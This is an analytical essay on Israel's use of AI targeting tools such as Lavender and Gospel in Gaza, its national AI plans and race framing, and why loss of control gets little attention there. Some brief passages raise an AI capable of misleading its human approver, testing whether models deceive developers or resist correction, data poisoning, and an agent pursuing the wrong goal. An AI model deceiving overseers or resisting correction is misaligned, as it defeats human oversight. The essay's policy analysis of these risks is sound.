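The army already used AI in Gaza before the war. IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, reports that Fire Factory, a system that analyses data to speed up the planning of air strikes, was first used in combat there in 2021. The later controversy is mostly about two systems that officers use before strike planning begins, to decide what or whom to attack. Critics describe both as targeting decision-support systems, military software that proposes or ranks targets for officers to approve.

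Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) combines data from separate sources and suggests buildings and other physical objects that may have a link to an armed group. The Israeli army says in an official statement that it first used the program in 2021 (IDF, 2024).

Lavender identifies people as potential targets. The fullest public account of it is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine published jointly with the Hebrew site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war.

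According to these officers, Lavender's developers gave it information about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program learned which characteristics they shared, then looked for them in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered their family home.

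Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. One of them, whom Abraham calls B., said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate should rise.

This makes the best-known figure about Lavender, 90 percent accuracy, hard to interpret. The officers said it came from a manual check of several hundred people about two weeks into the war, after which the army approved sweeping use of the program. With a random sample of 300, the margin of error would be only about 3 points. The larger uncertainty is whether the result still held when officers changed the threshold or the definition of a Hamas operative.

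B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. If 90 percent were militants, that would be 33,300, more than the roughly 30,000 Hamas members Israel thought were in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but B. also said that officers sometimes defined "Hamas operative" so broadly that Lavender marked police officers and civil defence workers. If Lavender was wrong about 10 percent, it misidentified 3,700 people, though nobody has shown how many of them the army attacked.

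### What officers approve

The army denies that either program selects targets. Its statement, last updated in October 2026, describes three stages of human approval. An analyst examines the intelligence and identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Abraham's sources describe something very different in the first weeks of the war:

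| Question | Officers' account to +972 Magazine | The army's account |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender produce? | Scores for almost everyone in Gaza and, at its peak, 37,000 potential targets | Links between existing pieces of intelligence on operatives, not a list of people to attack |
| Who identifies the target? | In effect the program, because officers had to treat its output almost as an order | A trained analyst, who may not rely on the program alone |
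| How thorough is the check? | About 20 seconds for a junior operative, mainly to confirm that the person was a man | An independent examination of the intelligence |
| How many civilian deaths are acceptable? | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior operative and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander | A commander must weigh each strike separately, not by category |

Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one officer. At an hour each, it would take more than 4,600 shifts. A careful review would have required many more analysts or a much shorter list.

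The army mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what people did, so both accounts could be accurate if practice departed from the rules, or if commanders counted a 20-second check as an examination. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether either happened. Fortune (2024) noted that Abraham's sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their accounts. Human Rights Watch (2024) criticised the use of such tools as a danger to civilians, but could not document when and where the army used them, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

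The army has also described its tools in different ways. On 2 November 2023 its spokesperson said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. In its later statement, the army said that the programs cannot generate targets on their own. It may have used "target" to mean a suggestion in the first statement and an approved target in the second. It also made the first when it wanted to show how hard it was hitting Hamas, and the second in response to accusations that it had broken the law.

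Accounts also differ on how Lavender reaches its results. The army told The National for *Data-driven deaths* that Lavender was "a rules-based machine", while Human Rights Watch says it relies on machine learning. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that learned to find "dangerous people" from lists of known militants. An analyst can read a written rule and object to it, but may find a pattern learned from data much harder to question, especially in 20 seconds.

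The army could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long analysts spent on each suggestion and how many suggestions they rejected. A high rejection rate would support its account. If analysts approved nearly everything within seconds, the formal stages of approval provided little scrutiny.

### More targets than before

Officers had much more to approve than in earlier wars. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that an AI-based targeting unit had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where the army had previously produced 50 in some years. In the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, the army attacked 15,000 targets, about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it attacked at most 6,231 in 51 days, about 122 a day.

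AI does not explain the whole increase. Abraham's sources said that before October 2023, the army permitted the killing of only senior commanders in their homes. After the attack, it extended this to every member of Hamas's military wing. The wider policy required more names than analysts could produce by hand, and Lavender helped supply them.

Ben Daniel (2026) makes a similar argument about political pressure in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. According to an account in the daily Yedioth Ahronoth, Netanyahu asked about 48 hours into the war why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army had not approved that many. Netanyahu answered that he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings.

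Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied targets that had been lacking and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate lawful decisions. By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. The army, however, told The Washington Post that the tools had "minimized collateral damage", according to The Jerusalem Post.

The army and Ben Daniel could both be partly right. A program might make each strike more accurate and still increase total civilian deaths by making many more strikes possible. If strikes quadrupled while deaths per strike fell by half, total deaths would double. The army's claim about accuracy therefore doesn't rule out Ben Daniel's claim about scale.

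### Whose control is in dispute

Even if the officers' account is entirely right, it does not describe loss of control over AI. People decided to attack junior operatives at home, set the number of civilians they were willing to kill, lowered the threshold and told officers to stop checking. Lavender made mistakes, but nobody alleges that it pursued a goal of its own or resisted correction, and commanders could have stopped using it at any time.

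The case is closer to people passively handing over control, which the Singapore Consensus also counts as a loss of control. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that hurried checks probably come from a mix of tired analysts, pressure to approve many targets and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". An army that works like this for years could lose the staff and skills it needs to work any other way. That would be a serious loss of human judgment, but commanders could reverse it by slowing down and hiring analysts.

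Some people do connect the programs with machines taking over. In The National, Tal Hagin, an open-source intelligence analyst in Israel, asks whether AI is already taking over command on the battlefield or is still an assistant. In the same article, an Israeli officer rejects the idea that Lavender has created a "dystopian future where machines are out of control". He was answering the accusation that AI was killing many innocent people, so even here "out of control" mainly meant deadly mistakes.

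The army's standard assurance that a human makes the decision addresses this dispute, but it would be less reassuring if the system were capable enough to mislead the person who approves its suggestions. Israelis who often hear this assurance may come to think that human approval is enough to keep AI under control, but no known survey has tested this.

### The argument in Israel and abroad

Criticism of the programs began in Israel. Abraham's sources were serving officers or reservists, and Local Call published their accounts in Hebrew. Others in Israel defended the technology. *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (Neustein, 2026), an opinion article in Israel National News, presents Lavender as an inevitable part of the conflict.

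Some of Abraham's sources defended it too. One argued that it was not worth an officer's time to check every junior militant. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said, and that made it easier. He saw the machine as a safeguard against the danger of human grief, which is nearly the reverse of the fear that AI will escape human control. However, a few officers cannot speak for the public.

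Lawyers and researchers abroad have focused on international law. The Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, published an analysis of misidentification, data collection and proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender breached humanitarian law. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), on the legal blog Opinio Juris, tries to reconcile the newspapers' allegations with the army's account.

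Foreign critics of Lavender therefore talk no more about AI takeover than Israeli ones do. But other countries, above all the United States, also have a separate and more prominent debate about extinction from AI. The Gaza dispute could explain why that debate is less prominent in Israel only if it had exhausted Israelis' interest in the dangers of AI, and there is little sign that it has.

Trust in the army may be one reason the allegations have not made more Israelis suspicious of AI. About four in five Jewish Israelis told JPPI in March 2026 that they trusted the army's senior command, so many would probably believe its assurances about human approval. But the question did not cover the army's software. Arab citizens, who rate AI as a greater danger to humanity than Jewish citizens do, may be more likely to see Lavender as a threat than as protection, but there is no known poll of their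 views on it.

### October 7 as a failure of technology

One might expect war to make Israelis more afraid of AI, especially the Gaza war, which began when the technology they trusted to protect them failed. Few countries have been harmed so badly by relying on machines.

Experts disagree about what went wrong. According to American Affairs, some blame the way the border defences depended on each other. When Hamas drones destroyed control towers, command centres and outposts lost contact, and the army could not organise a response. Others think the equipment was useful but commanders expected too much of it. These commanders believed that sensors and remote-controlled weapons could contain Hamas, so they moved soldiers away from the border.

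An earlier success had probably encouraged this confidence. In 2015 and 2016 young Palestinians who belonged to no organisation carried out a wave of stabbings and car attacks. Israeli intelligence built a profile of the typical attacker from traits such as social isolation and unusual posts on social media, then used AI to search large databases for people who matched it. The violence subsided within months. It might have done so anyway, but the security services credited the system and became keener on using computers for prediction. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender also looks for people who match a profile.

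Intelligence officers had less success with automatic translation. Unit 8200 introduced it in 2014 for less important Arabic messages, so that its analysts could concentrate on the rest. Senior officers later saw it as a replacement for analysts, although it handled muffled recordings poorly and translated idioms literally. One officer put its success rate at "50-50 on a good day". In 2021 the unit tested another product and approved it despite poor results. Sources in the unit allege that analysts improved the output before submitting it for final approval.

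Several Israelis had warned against this dependence before the attack. In 2017 Michael Milstein, a former intelligence officer, wrote that researchers who relied on social media and big data had only the illusion of understanding the people they studied, and warned of "a mighty crash against reality". Two years later Moshe Sharvit, a reserve colonel, observed that the army often seemed to treat new technology as the main or only way to solve painful operational problems. After October 2023 several retired intelligence officers blamed the failure partly on agencies trying to operate like high-tech companies.

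Their lesson was that the army needed more people who knew Arabic and understood Hamas, and more soldiers on the border. People who fear losing control of AI mostly worry that it can do more than its users expect, but this lesson was about users who expected too much. Someone who has just learned that the army's software mistranslated half of what it was given may therefore find an AI takeover less plausible.

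If the allegation about the translation test is true, the people who approved the product did not see how badly it performed. Governments that rely on developers' safety tests could make the same mistake with much more powerful AI. Israelis could have drawn that conclusion from October 7, but Milstein, Sharvit and the retired officers were concerned with the quality of intelligence.

The army did not become more cautious about AI in targeting. If Abraham's sources are right, it approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks after the attack. It urgently needed targets, and the program could supply them. American Affairs predicted in 2024 that the army would face some pushback against its reliance on technology, but also pressure to keep AI among its highest priorities.

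This critical tradition complicates the idea that attachment to the army makes people less afraid of AI. Some of the strongest critics of the army's technology are its own current and former officers. American Affairs also describes a divide between the secular liberals who dominate the technological units and the religious Zionists who increasingly fill combat and command posts. An Israeli could be devoted to the army and still think it relies too much on computers. A survey that tests the identity explanation should therefore measure trust in the army and pride in its technology separately.

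### Israel's position on autonomous weapons

In international talks, Israel has opposed binding limits on autonomous weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* explains that the term generally covers systems that identify, select and attack targets without a human authorising each attack. By the army's account, Gospel and Lavender fall outside this definition because a commander approves every strike.

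The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but others, including Israel, the United States and Russia, opposed this, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The meeting ended on 21 November with a promise to develop rules within two years, but left open whether they would be binding.

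Israel probably did not decide the outcome of the Geneva talks. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to Russian opposition. International action also has broad support outside the talks. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, reports in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* that 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly.

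Israel can oppose a treaty without contradicting the army's promise of human approval, since a government may intend to keep people in charge and still not want other states to enforce that commitment. A country that relies on superior technology to offset larger enemies also has more to lose from a ban. In 2021 Antebi advised Israel to follow international conventions and standards on AI in order to maintain its advantage.

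But Israel's position can be explained without the qualitative edge. The United States and Russia also opposed binding rules, and they are large countries with no such doctrine of the few against the many. All three countries produce arms on a large scale. The United States also has the loudest public argument about human extinction from AI, so a state's refusal to accept limits on autonomous weapons does not stop its citizens from worrying about losing control of AI.

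## The national AI program and the fear of falling behind

Netanyahu set up a committee under the former national security adviser Yaakov Nagel to speed up Israel's development of AI. In August 2025 it called leadership in the field "not a strategic option but an existential necessity". The committee was referring to the danger of Israel having too little AI, rather than the danger from the technology itself that researchers mean when they warn of existential risk.

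The committee used race framing, which presents AI as a contest between states in which the main danger is falling behind. Israeli planners had written about AI in similar terms since 2018, more than five years before the war.

### From an "arms race" to a modest program

In May 2018, on Netanyahu's instructions, the National Security Council chose Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania to lead a national plan for science and technology. Ben-Israel was the general who had advised the army to invest where it already led, and the two men had recently helped create Israel's cyber directorate. Hundreds of experts volunteered. They first asked which technologies were critical to Israel's security and its position as a high-tech power. In their report, they described an AI "arms race" and aimed to put Israel among the world's five leading countries within five years.

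Besides the 10 billion shekels, they asked for an AI directorate in the Prime Minister's Office and a supercomputer that would rank about 20th in the world. An appendix on ethics mapped the risks of AI and listed safety among its principles, but the main report recommended only minimal rules, to avoid holding back innovation.

Domestic politics stopped the plan. Officials from the Finance Ministry's budget department, the Innovation Authority and the Council for Higher Education objected to a new directorate, which would have overlapped with their work. Ben-Israel later recalled that Netanyahu had asked him to wait a month, until Netanyahu had won the next election. Israel then went through a series of inconclusive elections, and the government never discussed the recommendations, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of national preparedness.

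Telem, a forum of public bodies that fund research, asked the former chief scientist Orna Berry to lead a second committee. The committee's December 2020 report proposed that Israel lead "where it can", at about half the cost. It warned of a technological gap that might become "insurmountable" and leave Israel dependent on others. Bennett's government approved a first phase in *Government Resolution No. 212* (2021), partly to ensure the country's "technological and security soundness". Across two phases, governments approved only about a fifth of what the committee recommended.

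The state was slow to spend even the money it had budgeted for the program. The State Comptroller found that by the end of 2023, when the first phase was due to finish, the state had committed only 220 million of its 550 million shekels. It had spent 30 million of the 270 million shekels for supercomputing and awarded about 50 of the 1,000 scholarships that Berry's committee had recommended. Only the last 12 weeks of that phase fell during the war. The partners in the second phase did not sign an agreement until September 2024, more than a year and a half after the government had approved it.

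### How a falling rank became an emergency

The audit also gave politicians a simple measure of decline. Israel fell from 5th to 9th place between 2019 and 2024 in an AI index published by the British news company Tortoise Media, and from 20th to 30th between 2020 and 2023 in an index of how ready governments are for AI, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights.

In January 2025 Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin of INSS published a policy paper on Israel's decline in AI and the "urgent need" for a new strategy. They pointed out that outgoing US president Joe Biden had just tightened limits on exports of advanced processors, this time including those to Israel. The Trump administration later dropped the rules, but the rules had shown that even a close ally could restrict Israel's access to the technology.

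On 15 January the Knesset's AI subcommittee discussed an urgent motion from three members titled "Israel is deteriorating in AI compared with the rest of the world", according to the minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 9 מישיבת ועדת משנה של ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2025). The Knesset found time for AI in the second year of the war, and members used it to discuss how Israel compared with other countries.

Nagel's committee reported that August. It again wanted Israel among the top five countries in AI and recommended spending 25 billion shekels over five years. About 18 billion would pay for a state-owned supercomputer with some 60,000 processors by the end of 2029. The committee believed that whoever led the AI race would shape the world's politics and economy. Linking this to the old doctrine of the qualitative edge, it concluded that Israel's existence depended on leading in AI.

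Much of the criticism was about value for money. CTech's *Nagel Committee submits AI report to Netanyahu* noted complaints that the report had no cost-benefit analysis. Sobelman and Genkin made a more detailed case in INSS's *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*. Despite its subtitle, "Rushing Toward the AI Abyss", the article is about misspent money rather than human extinction. They argue that the committee pursued status symbols, and that a government can raise its rank without helping any of its citizens.

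According to Sobelman and Genkin, Israel's improvement in two AI rankings in 2024 was entirely due to a mistake. Oxford Insights and Stanford University, which publish the rankings, mistook Israel's non-binding AI policy of December 2023 for a national policy that the state had formally adopted.

They also doubted that the government should own a giant supercomputer. Companies have built nearly all the largest AI models, and most of what the committee wanted AI to do for citizens requires running models, which takes much less computing power than training them. They preferred a university computing centre, a smaller government one for sensitive data, and private data centres.

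Sobelman and Genkin still thought AI could contribute greatly to Israel's qualitative edge, and INSS had earlier recommended a supercomputer with at least 40,000 processors. Their dispute with Nagel was over how Israel should become stronger in AI. It dealt at length with processors and rankings but did not address whether people could keep control of the systems.

### The 2026 decision and the directorate

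The government created the National AI Directorate in 2025 with 120 million shekels for its first two years and promised a multi-year plan within 120 days, according to Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government*. Netanyahu appointed Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general and former head of the army's visual intelligence unit, to lead it that October. The cabinet did not approve the national program until 16 June 2026. The intervening campaign against Iran may have caused some of the delay.

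Israel National News reported that the decision set a goal of 100,000 processors for use in Israel. The decision also provided for a quantum computer, alliances with other countries, training, better public services and a national AI institute. Askal said the coming years would show which countries reached the forefront and which would have to rely on other countries' technology.

Details presented in August were much less ambitious. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* describes 30 hours of AI lessons a year for eighth and ninth graders and an effort to bring home 100 scientists, three of whom had agreed to come. The plan had no itemised budget. At $135,000 each, 100,000 of Nvidia's newest processors would cost $13.5 billion, more than Nagel's entire budget. Officials were reportedly willing to settle for 3,000 to 6,000 and encourage private companies to buy tens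 of thousands more. Israel's only civilian supercomputer had about 4,000 processors.

The goals and dangers in the four plans are similar, even though the sums differ widely:

| Plan | Goal | Money | Computing target | Danger to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Israel and Matania, 2018–2020 | Top five countries | 10 billion shekels recommended, none approved | A supercomputer ranked about 20th in the world | Losing an "arms race" |
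| Berry, 2020 | Lead "where it can" | 5.3 billion recommended, about 1 billion approved | A supercomputer for research, industry and the state | A lasting gap and dependence on others |
| Nagel, 2025 | Top five countries | 25 billion recommended | 60,000 processors owned by the state | Falling behind in a race |
| Directorate, 2026 | "Global AI superpower" | About 3 billion | 100,000 processors, most of them probably private | Dependence on others |

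The 3 billion shekels is Globes' figure for the directorate's budget in 2026 alone. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Ministry of Finance Launches Immediate NIS 1.6 Billion Package* reports a Finance Ministry figure of nearly the same amount for the whole national program, so the yearly sum may be much smaller.

### Safety in the plans

The government's summary of the June decision contains eight key provisions. None mentions loss of control, testing advanced models or an AI safety institute, a state body that tests such models and studies their dangers. Two provisions deal with harm. One creates a mechanism to plan for changes in the labour market, and the other includes work against deepfakes.

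The directorate has come closer to model safety elsewhere. In June Askal presented its strategy at the Israeli embassy in Washington. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports in *Israel's New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026) that he listed AI ethics among four areas of focus and described a track called "security for AI", meant to ensure that models are safe to use. Siskind connects this to studying how people can manipulate a model, poison its training data or turn it against the network it protects. A human attacker causes the harm in each case, but people who know how to find such weaknesses could also test whether a model deceives its developers or resists correction.

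In November Askal warned of losing control to foreign companies, rather than to AI itself. He expects AI to run electricity, water and health care soon. In five to seven years, countries without a plan could lose much of their sovereignty to the companies that supply the technology, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*. "Whoever controls it will control the switch of states," he said, as quoted in i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026). His answer included 2 gigawatts of power, the 100,000 processors and an Israeli foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build on.

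An Israeli model would protect the water supply if a foreign supplier cut off access to its AI during a crisis, but the model could still pursue the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent did. Askal also called for trustworthy AI, clear responsibility for what systems do, and protection against their abuse. Arutz 7, a Hebrew news site, reports that he also wanted flexible regulation and a public debate about ethics. These aims could include work on loss of control, but he is not known to have proposed any.

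Israel did launch a national AI institute on the day of that speech, but its purpose is to put AI to use. Askal's examples of problems for it to work on were fourth-grade mathematics, traffic on Highway 6 and a patient's first meeting with a doctor.

Earlier civilian documents treat safety in a similar way. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts "Safe AI" in the title of its chapter on the public sector and promises to protect citizens and their rights from the risks of AI. In its draft plan for the technology industry, *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), the authority identified the erosion of the industry's position as a "strategic risk" from AI.

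The State Comptroller has paid more attention than the planners to what could go wrong. In the 2024 audit, the Comptroller criticised the lack of approved regulation and insisted that people remain central to decisions. In a questionnaire published in June 2026, the Comptroller asked public bodies which risks they saw in their own use of AI. Of the 68 that answered, 74 percent chose information security, while between 7 and 12 percent chose each of lack of transparency, bias and damage to public trust. The options included operational failure but not losing control of a system.

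That omission is understandable because only 14 percent of the bodies had systems that used AI to make decisions, so most had little reason to think about an AI system they couldn't stop. It is more worrying that only 18 percent had adopted an AI strategy or policy, while Askal expects AI to run essential services within a few years.

### How the race disposes of the worry

Race framing can make fear of AI seem irrelevant to policy without showing that the fear is mistaken. Put as an argument against restraint, it has five steps:

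1. AI will decide which states are powerful.
2. Other states and companies will build it whatever Israel does.
3. Israeli restraint would therefore hardly reduce the danger to humanity.
4. It would, however, leave Israel weaker than its enemies or dependent on foreigners.
5. So restraint is itself a danger to the state.

Suppose that a catastrophe would do harm *H*, and that restraint would lower its probability by *d* but harm Israel by *C*. Restraint is worthwhile only if *d* × *H* is greater than *C*. The argument against restraint is that *d* is almost zero for a country of Israel's size, and it does not depend on how likely the catastrophe is. An official could privately put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent and still support every item in the Nagel plan.

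This may be why officials seldom discuss the danger. If nothing Israel does can change the outcome, a minister gains little by raising it. This reasoning would apply without the war, although the war makes the consequences of weakness much easier to imagine.

The argument is strongest for a country that could win the race or lose it narrowly, and Israel is not in that position. A few thousand processors, or even 100,000, would not put its government level with the largest American companies. Askal seems to recognise this. In June, according to The Jerusalem Post, he told a conference that the great powers were absorbed in an "arms race" over research, energy and models, while Israel's advantage lay in applying AI to physical systems such as aircraft and drip irrigation. A country with that strategy would lose little by accepting limits on training the most powerful models, because it doesn't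 plan to train them.

The argument also applies only to restraint in AI development. Testing a model before connecting it to the water system does not give Iran an advantage, and a power station that fails because nobody tested its software is a military weakness. So someone who accepts all five steps can still support an AI safety institute.

### What a small state could gain

A small state that can't control the pace of AI development has a particular interest in rules that bind the countries that can, because it would suffer from a catastrophe that began in California or Shenzhen and has no other way to influence what happens there. The 2025 national program contains a version of this idea. One of its aims is for Israel to help shape international standards so that it can "influence the future of AI" and keep its freedom of action, though a government can also use its part in the negotiations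 to weaken the rules.

Testing might give Israel influence as well as protection. Siskind reports that the Trump administration has begun a voluntary review that gives the US government 30 days to assess new models before release. She argues that this works only if the reviewers can tell what makes a model dangerous, and that Israel's skill in cybersecurity could help. FDD favours closer ties between the two countries, so it has a reason to stress what Israel can offer. But leading American developers already pay the Israeli-founded company Irregular to test their models, which suggests that the skill is real.

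In the formula, testing has a much lower *C* than giving up a technology, and its *d* could be higher because allies can use the results. One percent of Nagel's proposed budget would be 250 million shekels, about twice what the directorate received to set itself up.

Israel may also soon host some of the most advanced AI work. The Jerusalem Post confirmed in June that the United States was considering a secure AI base in the Negev desert, with server farms and facilities for training models, on land leased from Israel. Israel would then have powerful systems on its territory that it neither owned nor supervised. It would have a better case for asking what those systems could do if it had its own testing body.

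There are good objections to this reply. Companies decide who may test their models, and a small country can't force them to give it access. Stronger states might also use safety rules to keep technology from weaker ones, and Biden's export limits give Israelis some reason to suspect this. These are reasons not to rely on testing alone, but they don't make testing a threat to national security.

The directorate could build on work of this kind that some Israelis already do outside the national program. Amit Ashkenazi of Tel Aviv University's Shamgar Center, for example, contributed to the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, according to the center's *The 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026).

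### Short horizons and the startup ideal

Another explanation for the neglect of loss of control is that Israeli governments rarely plan far ahead for anything. The political theorist Eyal Chowers has described a "valorization of risk and discontinuity" in Zionism. On this view, religious ideas of sudden redemption, a revolutionary national movement and a constant sense of threat led Israelis to believe that circumstances could change overnight. Israel still has no constitution and no settled borders. A 2012 government report found that strategic thinking took place only in crises.

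The startup ideal treats this habit as a strength. Shimon Peres, the former president, called Israel "a perpetual start-up", and startups are supposed to improvise. At a conference in 2022, the year before the Hamas attack, Ben-Israel and Berry both described the lack of a national AI strategy as an advantage. Ben-Israel said that Israel "was born during a war, which is still not over", had never had a national defence strategy and had done very well without one. Governments that value agility this much may see rules written years in advance as a handicap.

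Constant threat can also make other concerns about technology look like luxuries. In 2018 Amnon Shashua argued against strict privacy rules for health data, saying that "our survival depends on technological advancement". The same reasoning would apply to almost any limit on AI.

Culture probably explains only part of this. The first plan failed because agencies defended their powers and Israel kept holding elections, both of which could happen in a country with no enemies. Israelis have also written one AI plan after another, but governments have carried out few of them. Askal looks five to seven years ahead when he warns about foreign companies, not much less than the decade covered by Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction.

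Whatever its source, the framing of AI as a race predates the war, and the targets have changed little. Nagel's supercomputer would rank about 20th in the world, like the one Ben-Israel and Matania proposed. Nagel's would cost far more, but Sobelman and Genkin consider the price broadly consistent with the earlier plans because the hardware cost of training AI models has been doubling every nine months. At that rate, costs rise eighteenfold in just over three years.

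The language used to describe AI became more dramatic, moving from "critical infrastructure" for Israel's future to an "existential necessity". War may have encouraged this change, but so may the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and Israel's fall in the rankings. Nagel's committee described the United States, China and the European Union as racing for leadership in AI, so officials could see AI this way without a war at home.

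## The economic weight of the technology sector

Israel has a practical reason to fear falling behind in AI because its economy depends heavily on technology. High-tech produced about 20 percent of GDP in 2023, twice the American share, according to *The Contribution of Israel’s High-Tech Sector to Economic Resilience and Macroeconomic Performance*.

The latest official figures on output, exports and jobs come from the Israel Innovation Authority's *The State of High Tech 2026* (2026), which adapts data from the Central Bureau of Statistics. The income tax figure is older and comes from an analysis by the government's chief economist, which CTech reported.

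| Measure | High-tech's total | Share of the Israeli total | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 352 billion shekels | 18.3% | 2025 |
| Exports | $85 billion | 58% | 2025 |
| Jobs | 400,000 | 11.4% | 2025 |
| Income tax on wages | 23.8 billion shekels | About 35% | 2021 |

High-tech's share of exports depends on what counts as an export. The authority leaves out startups, commerce and diamond processing. i24NEWS's *Israel sets new export record as overseas sales hit $169 billion* (2026) uses a wider total, which would put the share at about half.

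### What a slowdown would cost

The average high-tech employee produced 827,000 shekels of output in 2025. If one high-tech job in ten (40,000 jobs) disappeared or moved abroad, the lost output would be about 33 billion shekels a year, or 1.7 percent of GDP.

The state would also lose tax revenue. The Israel Innovation Authority (2024) calculated that the average high-tech employee paid 6,966 shekels a month in income tax in 2021, compared with 1,112 in the rest of the economy. At that rate, the loss from 40,000 workers would be about 3.3 billion shekels a year (40,000 × 6,966 × 12). Even if they all found average jobs in the rest of the economy, the state would lose about 2.8 billion, nearly as much as the AI directorate's reported budget for 2026.

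A weaker dollar can do similar damage, because the companies earn mostly dollars but pay salaries in shekels. The dollar fell from an average of 3.70 shekels in 2024 to 3.45 in 2025. Each dollar of the $85 billion in exports therefore brought in 0.25 shekels less, which cut output by 21 billion shekels, or 1.1 percent of GDP. The dollar has since fallen to 2.9 shekels. By the same method, a year at that rate would cost another 47 billion shekels, or 2.4 percent of GDP.

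The authority offers its calculation only as an illustration, partly because a weak dollar also makes imports cheaper. By that calculation, though, an AI law harsh enough to drive out a tenth of the industry would do less damage than the currency swing the industry already faces.

### What workers worry about

Most high-tech workers welcome AI, and those who fear it are worried about their jobs. In the Israel Innovation Authority's *New Survey Reveals High-Tech Employees Use AI as Part of Regular Workflow* (2025), conducted with the Brookdale Institute, 68 percent of more than 500 employees saw AI as an opportunity, 27 percent saw it as a threat, and 95 percent used it regularly.

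Concern was higher among people who might find it harder to replace a lost job. Forty percent of people in peripheral regions were significantly concerned about how technological change would affect their work, compared with 24 percent in the centre. The figures were 39 percent for employees without a degree and 26.5 percent for those with one. Nearly all the respondents were secular, educated Jews, so the survey provides little evidence about anyone else.

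AI has not caused many layoffs so far. In an employer survey by the Israel Innovation Authority (2026), 35 percent of high-tech companies had laid people off in the previous six months, but only 5 percent gave AI as one of the reasons. Still, the number of research and development employees fell by about 3,500 in 2025, the first drop in a decade. The authority thinks AI tools may explain part of the drop.

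The wider Israeli public expects AI to disrupt the economy more than their own careers. Aviram-Nitzan and Ben-Eliya (2026) analysed a late-2024 OECD survey in *סקר Risks That Matter בנושא השפעת ההתפתחויות הטכנולוגיות על שוק העבודה*. Among Israelis in the labour market, 28 percent thought AI was likely to replace them within five years, close to the OECD average. But 76 percent of the Israeli public expected AI to raise unemployment within five to ten years. Israelis also expected larger effects on the labour market, both good and bad, than people in other OECD countries did.

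Respondents wanted the state to help them adapt, and 86 percent supported more public spending on education and training. Relatively few supported limiting technological development. The survey was online and in Hebrew, so it probably included too few Arabs and Haredim, who seem more afraid of AI than other Israelis.

This survey also allows a rare comparison of worry about technology before and during the war. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the share of Israeli workers who expected to lose their jobs because they lacked skills in new technology rose by 7 points to 29 percent, compared with an average rise of 4 points across the OECD. If war crowded out all worry about technology, the Israeli rise should have been smaller than the average. With about 1,000 people in each survey, the margin of error on the Israeli change is about 4 points, so worry may not have grown faster in Israel, but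 there is no sign that it grew more slowly. However, war may reduce people's worry about their own jobs less than their worry about risks to humanity.

### How dependence could lower concern

Personal income is the most obvious way the technology sector could dampen concern about AI risk. The average high-tech salary is about 142 percent above the national average, according to the Knesset's research centre, and people may prefer not to think badly of the industry that pays them.

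The evidence for this is mixed. Aviram-Nitzan and Ben-Eliya found that 58 percent of workers in information and communication expected AI to raise unemployment, the lowest share in any field, compared with 84 percent in education. Yet workers in information, finance and similar well-paid fields were more likely to think AI would probably replace them personally. Between 25 and 34 percent thought so, compared with 11 to 17 percent in education, manufacturing and health.

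Familiarity with AI could also explain why technology workers are calmer about the wider economy. Israelis rank first in the world in use of Anthropic's model Claude relative to the working-age population, according to Ynet's *Israel’s high-tech R&D jobs fall for first time, raising brain drain fears*.

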